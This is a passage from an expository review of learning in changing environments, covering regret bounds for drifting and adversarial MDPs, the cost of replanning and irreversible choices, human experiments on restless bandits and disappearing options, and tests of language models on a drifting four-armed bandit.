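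The benchmark can also be too high. Suppose that trips earn nothing, waiting in North earns 1 on odd steps, and waiting in South earns 1 on even steps. If the conditions of any one step lasted forever, the courier could earn 1 on every step by waiting in the right depot, so $\rho_t^*=1$. But she can never earn a reward on two steps in a row, because the second reward is in the other depot and she has no step in which to drive there.

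Cheung and colleagues prove that the benchmark is nearly high enough when conditions change slowly. Let $V_r$ and $V_p$ be the variation budgets for rewards and transition probabilities, and let $D$ be the largest diameter of any step's MDP. If $T\ge V_r+2DV_p$, the best policy's expected reward exceeds the benchmark by at most

$$4(D+1)\sqrt{(V_r+2DV_p)\,T}.$$

The depots have a diameter of 1. If their payoffs move by a total of 1 over a million steps, the excess is at most 8,000, or 0.008 per step. (In the first courier example, payoffs move by 1 at every step, and the bound is larger than $T$.)

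The proof divides the horizon into windows of $W$ steps and treats each window as if its first step's conditions lasted throughout. This causes two errors. A policy might begin a window in an especially good state, but with a finite diameter no state is worth more than $2D$ above any other. Conditions also drift within the window, and a changed transition can do only limited harm, again because the state it leads to is at most $2D$ worse. The errors add up to at most

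$$\frac{4TD}{W}+2W(V_r+2DV_p),$$

and a suitable $W$ gives the result. Without a finite diameter, neither error has a limit.

### A learner with a sliding window

The algorithm that Cheung and colleagues propose has the unwieldy name SWUCRL2-CW, for "sliding window UCRL2 with confidence widening". UCRL2, which Jaksch and colleagues published in 2010, extends the idea of upper confidence bounds from arms to whole MDPs. For an MDP with $n$ states and an average of $m$ actions per state, the new algorithm repeats four steps:

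1. For each state and action, it counts the uses $N$ in the last $W$ steps, and computes the average reward and how often each next state followed.
2. It forms a confidence region around each estimate. For transitions, the region contains every distribution whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most $2\sqrt{2n\ln(nmT/\delta)/N}+\eta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error and $\eta$ is the widening.
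3. Among all MDPs that fit within the regions, it finds one with (almost) the highest long-run average reward, together with a policy that achieves it.
4. It follows this policy until the clock reaches a multiple of $W$, or until it has used some action in some state as often as in the $W$ steps before the policy began.

The third step makes the learner monitor for changes. If it hasn't used an action within the window, the confidence region for that action allows any next state, so the most favorable MDP has the action leading to a very good state. The learner then goes back to test the action, and unlike a bandit learner, it may have to pass through other states first. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019), a longer version of the study, explains that the diameter matters so much because the learner has to visit every state often enough to collect data,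 and it loses more when states are hard to reach.

With the best choice of $W$ and $\eta$, the regret is at most

$$D\,(V_r+V_p+1)^{1/4}\,n^{2/3}\,m^{1/2}\,T^{3/4},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. For a stationary MDP, UCRL2's regret grows like $\sqrt T$. When there is only one state, a different window gives the $T^{2/3}$ rate that is the best possible for drifting bandits. For MDPs that restart in episodes, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, cite an algorithm that also reaches $T^{2/3}$, so the power of 3/4 isn't a general limit.

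The guarantee is informative only over long horizons. With ten states, two actions, a diameter of 5 and budgets of 1 each, the bound falls below $T$ only after about 3.5 million steps, even with the constants and logarithmic factors set to 1.

The best window and widening depend on $V_r$ and $V_p$. To avoid needing these values, Cheung and colleagues divide the horizon into blocks and let a second algorithm choose both settings for each block, treating every pair of settings as an arm. Because the reward from one block depends partly on the state in which the previous block ended, they use a version of Exp3 that works even against an opponent who reacts to its choices. The regret bound stays the same.

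### A lift that seems broken

Algorithms of this kind usually do better with tighter confidence regions, but Cheung and colleagues justify the widening $\eta$ with an example in which tight regions badly misrepresent the MDP.

The example is like a lift between two floors, with two buttons on each floor. At any time, one button works on both floors and the other does nothing. A learner who knew which one worked could always change floors in one step, so the diameter is 1. The working button changes every 10,000 steps, and the learner uses a window of 40,000 steps.

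| Steps | Button that works | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10,000 | 2 | presses 1 downstairs and stays there |
| 10,001–20,000 | 1 | goes up with its first press, then presses 2 and stays there |
| 20,001–30,000 | 2 | presses 1 upstairs and stays there |
| 30,001–40,000 | 1 | goes down with its first press, then presses 2 and stays there |

In 40,000 steps, the lift has moved twice. On each floor, button 1 has worked once in 10,001 tries and button 2 has not worked in 9,999 presses. Based on these averages, a trip between floors would take 10,001 steps. In general, the estimated diameter grows in proportion to the window's length, even though every MDP that generated the data has a diameter of 1.

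Ordinary, unwidened confidence regions don't correct this. With a horizon of a million steps and $\delta=0.1$, they allow a button to work at most 8.4% of the time, so even the most favorable MDP in them has a diameter of about 12. As the window length $W$ increases, the regions shrink and this diameter grows at least on the order of $\sqrt{W/\ln W}$.

An inflated diameter weakens the regret bound because the analysis multiplies every error in the transition probabilities by the largest difference in value between states, which can be up to twice the diameter. When an MDP changes only a few times, a learner can restart often enough that most of its estimates use data from a single MDP. According to Cheung and colleagues, this is how earlier work reached a $T^{2/3}$ rate for switching MDPs. Under steady drift, the MDP changes within every window, so restarting cannot isolate data from a single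 MDP.

The example has a limit. The learner's button presses follow a script designed to mislead it, and nobody has to show that an algorithm without widening would press the buttons in this order. The result is a bound on the diameter, not on regret. (In their simulations, Cheung and colleagues found that their algorithms did better than existing ones.)

### Why widening helps

Widening the confidence regions by $\eta$ lets the learner assume that each lift button works with probability at least $\eta/2$. With $\eta=0.2$, the most favorable MDP then has a diameter of at most 10, regardless of the window's length.

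The general argument has two cases each time the algorithm computes a new policy. In the first, the current transition probabilities lie inside the widened regions. The regions then contain an MDP with a diameter of at most $D$, so the values of any two states differ by less than $2D$ in the MDP that the algorithm selects. However, this MDP may be wrong by an extra $\eta$ at every step, which adds about $DT\eta$ to the regret.

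If the current probabilities lie outside the regions, some transition must have moved by more than $\eta$ within the last $W$ steps. That uses more than $\eta$ of the variation budget, so it can happen in at most $V_p/\eta$ separate windows. Even if the learner receives no reward for about $W$ steps each time, its total loss is only about $V_pW/\eta$.

Suppose $T$ is a million, $W=2{,}500$, $V_p=6$ and $D=1$. With $\eta=0.01$, the loss from the second case could be 1.5 million, which is more than the horizon. The two terms are equal at $\eta\approx0.12$, where each is about 122,000.

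Widening is unnecessary if, for every pair of states, the same action always leads from the first to the second with at least some minimum probability. The lift doesn't satisfy this condition because, although there is always a button that works, that button changes over time. In the longer version of their study, Cheung and colleagues show that an inventory problem with a fixed ordering cost satisfies the condition under a mild assumption about demand.

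### When an opponent picks the transitions

The bounds so far are useful only if the transition probabilities change little in total. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner whose opponent can choose new transitions in every episode. Each episode restarts from the beginning and lasts $H$ steps, and the learner sees only the states it visits and the rewards it collects.

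Their hard case works like a combination lock. At each step, the learner is in one of two rooms, marked 0 and 1, and chooses between two actions. One room is on the path to a final reward, and the correct action there depends on the room's mark and on a hidden bit for that step. The hidden bits never change, so a fixed policy that uses the right bits always stays on the path. But the opponent assigns the marks at random in each episode, so the learner can't tell from a mark whether it is still on the path. Only the final reward shows whether all its guesses were right.

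The problem is then as hard as a bandit with $2^H$ arms, one for each combination. Over $E$ episodes, every learner's regret is at least a constant times

$$\min\left(\sqrt{2^HE},\;E\right)$$

in the worst case. With 20 steps, there are about a million combinations, and the learner loses a fixed share of the reward for roughly the first million episodes. This is static regret, so the difficulty doesn't come from a benchmark that keeps switching.

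Learning becomes possible again when the learner is compared with a weaker benchmark than the best fixed policy. Tian and colleagues use the reward that the learner could guarantee against the worst possible opponent. Their algorithm falls short of this benchmark by an amount that grows like $E^{2/3}$, and the bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. The learner can therefore come to match the benchmark on average, even when it can't find the best response to what the opponent actually does.

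The exponential loss comes from missing information. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) shows that this loss disappears if the learner sees each episode's full transition probabilities after the episode ends, even if it sees rewards only for the actions it took. If the learner also sees all the rewards, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3nE\ln m}$. But finding a good policy is still computationally hard.

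### Limited interference

Between fixed transitions and a free opponent, regret can rise gradually. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure how far the transitions stray from a single reference:

$$C=\min_{p'}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\left\|p_{i,h}(\cdot\mid s,a)-p'_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\right\|_1.$$

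Here $p_{i,h}$ is the set of transition probabilities at step $h$ of episode $i$, and $p'$ is the fixed set that minimizes the total. Their algorithm has static regret of about $\sqrt E+C$, ignoring its dependence on the size of the MDP. The rewards can change arbitrarily, and the algorithm doesn't need $C$ as an input.

This algorithm also widens its confidence regions by an amount proportional to $C/N$ after $N$ uses of an action. The widening shrinks as $N$ grows because a fixed amount of interference has less effect on a larger sample.

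$C$ is small when disturbances are brief and large when a change is permanent. Suppose an opponent redirects one transition in each of 50 scattered episodes out of 10,000. Each redirection adds 2 to $C$, so $C=100$, the same as $\sqrt E$. If one transition instead changes permanently halfway through, $C$ is 10,000 and the bound is too large to be useful. The variation budget used for drift would be only 2 for this change. $C$ therefore suits a learner who expects conditions to return to normal.

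It also gives a poor guarantee if one step is open to interference in every episode, as when a communication network has a single vulnerable router. Schlisselberg and colleagues let the opponent control the transitions at $\Lambda$ steps of each episode, while the others stay fixed. If these $\Lambda$ steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, its regret against the best policy that looks only at the current state and step is at most about

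$$H\sqrt{E\,n^3\,m^{\Lambda+1}}.$$

If there are two actions and 20 steps, and the opponent controls two of the steps, the exponential factor under the root is 8 instead of about a million.

The method separates what the opponent controls from what stays fixed. The chance that a packet reaches its destination by a given route depends on where the vulnerable router sends it, which the opponent can change every time. But once the router has sent the packet to a particular node, the chance of success from there stays the same. The learner can therefore combine data from all episodes to estimate the chance of success from each node the router might choose.

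If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, it runs one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of steps and uses Exp3 to choose among the copies. If two of 20 steps are vulnerable, it needs up to 190 copies. This adds a regret term that grows like $E^{2/3}$, which Schlisselberg and colleagues suspect is higher than necessary.

They also report a 2026 result by Wang and colleagues showing that when an opponent picks the transitions, the best policy may need to remember the whole episode so far. In an MDP with fixed dynamics, the current state and step are enough. The history can help against an opponent because early transitions can reveal which dynamics the opponent has chosen for the episode. A policy that uses this information is tracking the dynamics within the episode.

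### The time needed to replan

A learner that knows exactly what has changed must still compute how to respond. Papadimitriou and Peng study this computation on its own. After each update to a finite-horizon MDP, an algorithm must approximate the value of the starting state. An update can change the reward for one action in one state and can shift probability from one next state to another.

They prove that, in the worst case, the average time per update over a long sequence of updates is almost proportional to $nmH$, the number of combinations of state, action and step. With a million states, ten actions and 20 steps, that is 200 million. The bound applies even if the algorithm only has to tell whether the best policy is worth at least $H/4$ at some point in the sequence or never worth more than $H/100$.

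The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), a widely accepted conjecture about the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $k$ variables satisfies a list of logical conditions. Roughly, the conjecture is that no algorithm can be much faster than trying all $2^k$ assignments once the individual conditions can be long enough.

Papadimitriou and Peng use a known consequence of SETH: given two lists of $q$ small sets, no algorithm can decide in much less than $q^2$ time whether some set in the second list is contained in a set in the first. They encode this problem as a changing MDP. The agent picks a set from the first list, and one of its elements is then drawn at random. The element leads to a reward only if it also belongs to the current set from the second list.

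A sequence of updates encodes the sets of the second list in the MDP, one at a time. If one of them lies inside a set in the first list, the best policy has a higher value while that set is encoded. Since the sets are small, going through the second list takes only slightly more than $q$ updates. If each update took much less than $q$ time, this procedure would solve the problem faster than SETH allows. The full proof stacks several layers of this construction to make the difference in value large.

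Adding a new action is much easier. Papadimitriou and Peng give a method whose time per added action depends on the horizon and the required accuracy but not on the number of states. A new action can only raise values, whereas a changed transition can raise or lower them.

These are worst-case results, and many changes in practice affect only a few states. Papadimitriou and Peng regard the lower bound as a warning sign and suggest that solving the problem from scratch may be better than repairing the old solution. A tracker has to keep acting while it computes, so the computation is a burden in addition to regret.

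### One-way doors

A finite diameter at every step doesn't guarantee that the learner can recover from a mistake. For example, an environment could have three states in a circle and a single action that moves the learner clockwise on odd steps and counterclockwise on even steps. Each step's MDP has a diameter of 2, but a learner that starts in the first state goes to the second and back forever, and never reaches the third.

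The regret bound is uninformative in this example because the transition probabilities change too much. The bound is below $T$ only if $V_p$ is less than $T/(D^4n^{8/3}m^2)$, which is about $T/300$ for the circle. Each reversal adds 2 to $V_p$, so there can be at most one reversal every 600 steps on average. The learner needs only two steps to reach the third place, so it usually has ample time to recover when the bound is informative.

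If recovery is impossible, a single change can cause a loss proportional to the horizon. In the example with the hallway (reward 0.4 per step) and the two rooms an agent can't leave (1 in A, 0 in C), suppose the rooms either swap rewards halfway through the horizon or never swap. The table shows how much each plan loses compared with an agent that knows whether the swap will happen.

| | Enter A at once | Wait until halfway, then enter the better room |
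|---|---|---|
| The rooms never swap | 0 | $0.3\,T$ |
| The rooms swap halfway | $0.2\,T$ | 0 |

In both cases, waiting for only part of the first half is worse than entering A at once. A learner does best by waiting with probability 0.4, which gives an expected loss of $0.12\,T$ in either case. The rewards change by only 1 in total, and the transitions don't change. With a finite diameter, the same amount of change would allow regret of order $T^{3/4}$ or less.

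Assuming a finite diameter when there isn't one can be dangerous. SWUCRL2-CW treats an untried action as possibly excellent, so it will try the action even if the learner can't return to its earlier states afterwards. This is a sensible way to monitor for changes when the learner can return, but otherwise the learner gives up its other options for information it may never be able to use.

Episodes let the learner solve this problem by trial and error. If it returned to the hallway every 1,000 steps and the rooms always swapped at step 500, it would soon find that waiting yields more reward. It could learn to preserve an option this way because each mistake would affect at most one episode. A learner with only one run needs to know beforehand how likely the swap is, and neither a variation budget nor a count of changes provides this information.

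None of the theorems above covers a single run with irreversible actions. Cheung and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric on MDPs in which some states can't be reached from others, but it assumes fixed dynamics, which remove the main reason for waiting in the hallway. The low regret of a tracking algorithm under these theorems is therefore evidence that tracking works when the learner can recover from its mistakes. It leaves open how much reward an agent should give up to avoid a mistake it can't undo.

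## Experiments with people

Psychologists have tested how people handle small versions of these problems. In most of their experiments, the options (arms) drift but never disappear, so monitoring is the only good reason to give up immediate reward. In a few, an option disappears if a participant neglects it, so participants also have to decide how much reward to give up to keep it.

### Four slot machines that drift

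In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006), 14 people played four slot machines in a brain scanner. The machines paid points that players could exchange for money, and each machine's average payoff drifted at random, independently of the others. Players saw only the payoff of the machine they chose. In interviews afterward, 11 of the 14 said they sometimes tried different machines to find out which paid best, and otherwise played the one they thought was best.

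To test such reports against players' choices, a researcher has to estimate what a player believed about every machine on every trial. Daw and colleagues estimated these beliefs with a Kalman filter, a method from the 1960s for tracking a moving target from noisy measurements. Speekenbrink Lab's *Modeling reinforcement learning (Part I)* (2019) explains how the filter applies to options whose payoffs drift.

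Suppose that an option's mean payoff moves on each trial by a random amount with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$, and that the reward $R_t$ adds noise with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The filter describes the player's belief about the option by an estimate $m_t$ and a variance $v_t$, which measures how unsure she is. If she chooses the option on trial $t$, the belief changes as follows:

$$k_t=\frac{v_{t-1}+\sigma_\xi^2}{v_{t-1}+\sigma_\xi^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2},\qquad m_t=m_{t-1}+k_t\,(R_t-m_{t-1}),\qquad v_t=(1-k_t)(v_{t-1}+\sigma_\xi^2).$$

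The gain $k_t$ is the share of the surprise that she adds to her estimate. If she doesn't choose the option, $k_t$ is zero and her estimate stays the same, because the option's value is as likely to have risen as fallen. Her uncertainty still grows by $\sigma_\xi^2$ per trial.

*Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem* (Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis, 2015) describes an experiment with four options, 200 choices, and both variances set to 16. With these settings, a player who keeps choosing the same option eventually moves her estimate 62% of the way toward each new reward. If she then ignores the option for ten trials, she moves her estimate 92% of the way toward the next reward from it. In a simpler model with a fixed learning rate, the percentage would be the same in both cases.

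For this kind of drift, the filter gives the best possible estimates if the player knows both variances. Researchers combine it with a rule for how she chooses. The softmax rule picks option $j$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\gamma m_j)$, so she is more likely to choose options with higher estimates, but uncertainty has no effect. Upper confidence bound rules (which here add $\beta$ standard deviations to each estimate) and Thompson sampling take uncertainty into account.

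The table gives the probability, under each of these rules, that a player with two options goes back to the one she left, with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=1.96$. Her current option has an estimate of 60, and the other had an estimate of 50 when she left it.

| Trials for which she has ignored the other option | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Upper confidence bound | 0% | 100% | 100% |
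| Thompson sampling | 11% | 25% | 37% |

The softmax player gives up reward and learns something by doing so, but she is no more likely to check an option when her information about it is old. Players who follow the other two rules are more likely to check it then, and in this sense they monitor the options.

### Whether people monitor

Daw and colleagues found that softmax described their players best. It did better than a rule that picks the best-looking machine most of the time and otherwise picks at random. When they allowed a bonus for uncertain machines, the best-fitting bonus was negligible, so the players apparently did not favor the machines they knew least about. They still explored often. By the model's estimates, they chose a machine other than the best-looking one in 1,515 of 4,161 choices, or 36%.

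During these exploratory choices, the scans showed more activity in the frontopolar cortex, a region at the front of the brain associated with controlling behavior. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence that people explore by overriding a tendency to exploit, instead of adding a bonus for information to each machine's value. But the scans aren't evidence independent of the model, because they used the model to identify which choices were exploratory.

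Other evidence suggests that people monitor the options. Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis found that many participants chose each option according to the probability that it was the best, as in Thompson sampling. *Chasing Unknown Bandits*, a review of such experiments, concludes that people do seek out uncertain options. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts suggest that the findings conflict because people want the new rewards an unknown option may bring but also want to avoid its possible dangers.

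Habit makes these motives harder to measure. A player usually knows most about the option she keeps choosing, so a habit of repeating choices can look like a dislike of uncertainty and hide an interest in neglected options. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* compares eight models of play on Daw and colleagues' task, some of which include a bonus for repeating the last choice. Models that used a Kalman filter consistently outperformed those with a fixed learning rate. Recent work on similar tasks also finds that models fit better when they allow for both repetition and a bonus for uncertainty.

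### Sudden changes without warning

A more recent experiment was designed to separate uncertainty from reward and habit. In blocks of 96 trials, 59 people chose between two options whose mean payoffs jumped between three levels without warning. People normally know most about the options they like best, so the experimenters dictated the choice on some trials to break this link. They also occasionally asked participants to estimate the payoffs and say how confident they were.

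Among the 56 players who did better than chance, the average effect of uncertainty was close to zero, with a slight tendency to avoid the less certain option. But individuals ranged from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it, and these differences partly persisted between sessions on different days (correlation 0.49). More anxious players avoided uncertainty more. A negligible average bonus, like the one Daw and colleagues found, could therefore arise even if some players monitored uncertain options and others avoided them.

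Even so, uncertainty explained little of what people did. The full model gave their actual choices an average probability of 71.8%. Removing the difference in uncertainty between the options lowered this by only 0.1 percentage points, while removing expected reward lowered it by 7.3 and removing the tendency to repeat choices lowered it by 5.7. People also tended to stay with an option after a surprisingly good result and leave it after a surprisingly bad one, and they relied on this rule more when they were less certain.

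These habits did not lower players' scores much. Players earned an average of 54.0 points per choice, compared with 49.5 for random choice and 55.1 for a simulated player using the model's best settings. They therefore achieved about 80% of the simulated player's improvement over random choice.

The players also acted as if payoffs changed more often than they did. Each option had about a 4% chance of jumping on any trial, but the model fitted their choices best with an assumed chance of 16%. A player with this belief expects a jump about every 6 trials instead of every 24, so she discards old information too soon. In *Why so gloomy?*, Guo finds that people seem to assume change even when reward rates are stable. They also expect lower rewards than they should, and Guo's simulations suggest that, if people choose by softmax, this pessimism partly makes up for their mistaken belief in change.

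But people don't overreact to change in every task. Konstantinidis (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, describes evidence that people rely too much on their latest experiences and evidence that they rely too much on their first ones. Ferguson, Fyshe and colleagues (2023), in *Humans Adopt Different Exploration Strategies Depending on the Environment*, had 30 people play both a changing bandit and a stationary one, and concluded that people explored the two differently.

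Some players may not compare the options at all. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, 258 people chose between two decks of cards whose shares of aces changed over time. The paper favors an explanation based on studies of how animals look for food: people decide whether to stay with the current deck or leave it, without working out which deck is better. A player who strictly followed this rule would check the other deck only when she was disappointed with her own, so she could miss an improvement in the other deck.

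### Doors that close

When options can disappear, people may visit them to keep them available as well as to learn about them. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) ran four experiments to test whether the threat of losing an option makes people invest more in it.

In the first experiment, 157 people each had 100 clicks to spend in a computer game with three rooms. Clicks inside any of the rooms paid 3¢ on average, but the spread of payoffs differed between rooms. Clicking on a door moved the player to that room and paid nothing. All the doors stayed open for one group, while for the other, every click shrank the two unused doors by 1/15 of their original width. A door that shrank to nothing disappeared for the rest of the game, but clicking on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

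Players switched rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors stayed open and 16.7 times when unused doors shrank. To keep all three shrinking doors open, a player has to switch about every seven clicks, or about 14 times in a game. Players whose doors stayed open earned 8% less than they would have by staying in one room, and those whose doors shrank earned 14% less. But Shin and Ariely point out that the players didn't know that the rooms paid the same on average, so some of this switching was reasonable exploration.

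The second experiment tested whether better information would remove the effect. Some of its 105 players had a practice game first, and others learned from the instructions that all three rooms had the same average payoff. Both groups switched less than players without this information, but the threat of closing doors increased their switching by about as much as it did for the others. It also made players keep going back to rooms they had little interest in. When doors could close, players last visited the room they dropped first at about click 27, compared with click 10 when doors stayed open.

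Players under threat were also more likely to enter another room, click once and return to the previous room. Such a trip uses three clicks for one new payoff, which makes it an inefficient way to learn about a room, but it keeps the door open. These trips were rare, averaging 0.36 per player under threat and 0.07 otherwise.

In the third experiment, players had 100 practice clicks, and half of the players paid a visible fee of 3¢ per switch. Players switched 13.3 times under threat and 5.4 times without it, and the fee did not significantly change this difference. According to Shin and Ariely's list of payoffs, a click in this experiment paid 10¢ on average, so the fee raised the price of a switch from 10¢ to 13¢. They describe the fee as doubling the price, but the increase was much smaller, so the result is weaker evidence of how people respond to a high price than they suggest.

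### Aversion to loss or a wish for flexibility

A player might keep a door open because she wants to be able to use it later, or because she dislikes seeing it disappear. Shin and Ariely's fourth experiment separated these motives by letting some players bring back a vanished door. The rooms now also differed in average payoff, paying 2.5¢, 3¢ and 3.5¢.

| Condition | Average number of switches |
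|---|---|
| Doors stay open | 6.1 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Doors vanish and return for free | 10.4 |
| Doors vanish and return for 6¢ | 13.0 |
| Doors vanish and return for 30¢ | 12.1 |

If a player can bring a vanished door back for free, she loses nothing by letting it disappear, because clicking the box above the missing door takes her into the room just as clicking the door would have. Someone who cares only about flexibility should therefore play as if all the doors stayed open. But players switched significantly more than that, about as much as players whose doors vanished for good. The price of bringing a door back also made no clear difference.

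Shin and Ariely conclude that people keep doors open mainly because they are averse to loss. The free-return condition is strong evidence that flexibility is not the only motive, but the experiment had only 91 players in five groups. In a separate test, they varied how noticeable the disappearing doors were and found no effect on play, so the sight of shrinking doors is unlikely to explain the result.

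### Casinos that were said to change

Average payoffs in the door game never changed, so a spare door was worthless to a player who already knew the best room. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) argue that outside the laboratory, the value of spare options depends on how use affects them. An animal that eats the food in one place needs somewhere else to go, but someone learning an instrument does better by staying with it. This matches the theory of rested arms, where the best policy commits to one arm if payoffs rise with use but may alternate between arms if they fall.

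Sixty-three German students played a version of the door game with three casinos, each with three slot machines in separate rooms. The students heard that payouts rose the longer a player stayed in a room in one casino, fell in another, and did not change in the third. They also heard that a machine's payouts would return to their original level whenever the player changed rooms. Each student had 100 clicks per casino, and changing rooms used one click. For some students, a room closed after 15 clicks without a visit.

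In the casino described as stable, the threat of closure raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was largest in the casino whose machines were said to get worse, where a spare room would have been most useful. Students switched less in the casino whose machines were said to improve, but even there, those under threat switched more than those who were not. Expectations thus changed how much students did to preserve their options.

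None of the machines actually changed with use. In each student's first casino, the three rooms gave 50, 55 and 60 points on average throughout, so changing rooms lost about 55 points. The extra switches under threat in the stable casino therefore lost students about 190 points out of more than 5,000. In the casino that was supposed to get worse, students kept switching for longer, even though their own results should have shown no decline. Their behavior fitted what they had been told, but the experiment can't show how well people would manage options that really wear out.

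Neth and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Ejova, Navarro and Perfors in which players choosing among nine options were more willing to abandon inferior ones when the differences between the options were easier to see.

### Options that drift and vanish

Spare options are more useful when payoffs drift, because an option that looks inferior now may become the best one later. Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, ran two experiments with 700 participants in which payoffs drifted and options could disappear. Participants made 50 choices per game among six options, and any option they left unchosen for 15 choices in a row vanished. The experiments compared three speeds of drift.

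To keep a spare option alive, a player must choose it about once in every 15 choices. If she keeps all five spares alive, she spends a third of her choices on them. If she plays only one option from the start, the others vanish after the 15th choice, and the average number of live options over the whole game is 2.5. The table shows the actual averages.

| Average number of live options | Slowest drift | Middle | Fastest drift |
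|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Experiment 2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

People kept more options available when payoffs changed faster in Experiment 1, but not in Experiment 2, where one option could become much better than the rest. Both results are somewhat consistent with option preservation, because faster drift gives an inferior option a better chance of catching up but can also make one option so much better that the others are unlikely to overtake it.

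Navarro and colleagues compared the participants with a Kalman filter that chose by Thompson sampling. This model described people's behavior very well when options could not vanish. When options could vanish, the model ended a game with one or two still available, while people ended with about three or four. People also chose good options less often than the model did.

People didn't necessarily keep too many options, because the model doesn't account for neglected options disappearing. An optimal player would consider the loss of future choices, so she might also keep more options alive than the model does.

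Suppose a spare option was 20 points worse than the current one when the player last tried it. She has since ignored it for 14 choices, and it will vanish unless she chooses it now. The spare drifts with a standard deviation of 4 points per choice, while the current option stays constant. Choosing the spare loses 20 points on average, but there is a 10% chance that it is now the better option. Being able to switch to it adds an average of 0.7 points per remaining choice, so one visit gains more than it loses on average if more than about 28 choices remain. (This assumes that one visit reveals the spare's mean payoff, and ignores its later drift.) If the drift is twice as fast, about 4 remaining choices are enough, and if there is no drift, no number of remaining choices is enough.

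In a 50-choice game with moderate drift, such a player should therefore visit the spare at choice 15 but might let it vanish at choice 30. Optimal play is much harder to work out with six drifting options, each with its own deadline. The comparison with the model shows that people respond to the threat of disappearance, but not whether they respond too much.

The gap may be due to loss aversion, as in the door game. Or people may be hedging against their own limited foresight, since someone who can't work out which option she will want later can keep several and decide then. In Experiment 1, people kept more options when payoffs drifted faster, which fits hedging better because a fixed dislike of losing options would not by itself produce that increase. But people also kept 4.6 options on average with the slowest drift, where spare options are least likely to become useful.

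That figure could still reflect hedging if people expected more change than there was, as they seem to in other bandit tasks. But a mistaken belief in change can't explain how people played the door game with free returns, because a player had no need to visit a door just to keep it, however much she thought the rooms might change. In that game, at least, people seem to have been avoiding the loss itself.

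When options drift and vanish, people may visit spare options both to hedge and because they are averse to loss. Letting players restore a vanished option for free in Navarro and colleagues' task would help to separate these motives. Hedging would then give players no more reason to visit spare options than in a game where nothing vanishes, so any extra visits would point to an aversion to loss.

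## Learned policies in tests and in use

A language model, a program trained to continue text, can play a bandit without further training. The experimenter writes the rules and all earlier choices and rewards into the prompt, asks for the next choice, and adds the result to the next prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed during the game, so the model can adjust to changed payoffs only by using the text in its prompt.

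### Four drifting slot machines again

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave Daw's task with four drifting slot machines to six language models: GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-2.0-flash and Gemini-2.5-flash from Google, and V3 and R1 from DeepSeek. Each model played 15 games of 300 rounds in each condition. The study compared the models' choices with those of 31 people who had taken a placebo in the experiment reported in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*.

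The machines started with average payoffs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. The averages drifted at random with a pull toward 50, so a machine's expected distance from 50 halved about every 42 rounds.

All the models except R1 played under two conditions, one with little or no written reasoning before each choice and one with more. The table shows average regret, measured against the machine that paid most in each round. (Even a player who knew every machine's average would have some regret, because this benchmark also knows the noise.)

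| | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,599 | 2,473 |
| o3-mini | 3,064 | 1,804 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 3,686 | 1,504 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2,551 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,089 | 1,678 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 1,532 |

People had an average regret of 1,509, or about 5 points per round. A UCB algorithm designed for fixed payoffs had 2,308. Every model did worse than this algorithm with little or no reasoning, but only GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse than people with more reasoning. The other models' differences from people are too small to interpret, given standard errors of about 170 to 250 points.

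Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each player chose the machine with the best average so far. This share stayed fairly steady for people, but for the models it varied widely and typically peaked around round 50, as it did for UCB. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models and UCB committed to a machine early, as if payoffs were fixed, and adjusted only after enough evidence of change had built up. The prompt described rewards as uncertain but included nothing about payoffs drifting, so fixed payoffs were a reasonable first guess.

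### Did the models avoid what they didn't know?

To find out whether players sought out uncertain machines, Zhang and colleagues fitted a softmax rule to their choices. The probability of choosing machine $k$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\beta\left[Q_k+\phi S_k+\rho\,\mathbf 1\{k\text{ was the last choice}\}\right]\right),$$

where a Kalman filter supplies the estimated payoff $Q_k$ and its standard deviation $S_k$. The uncertainty bonus $\phi$ is positive for a player who favors uncertain machines, and $\rho$ measures the habit of repeating a choice.

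The average bonus was 0.9 for people and negative for every model, from −2.5 for DeepSeek-R1 to −10.5 for GPT-4o-mini with reasoning. When a machine's estimated reward has a standard deviation of 5 points, people choose as if the reward were about 4 points higher than estimated, and R1 chooses as if it were about 12 points lower.

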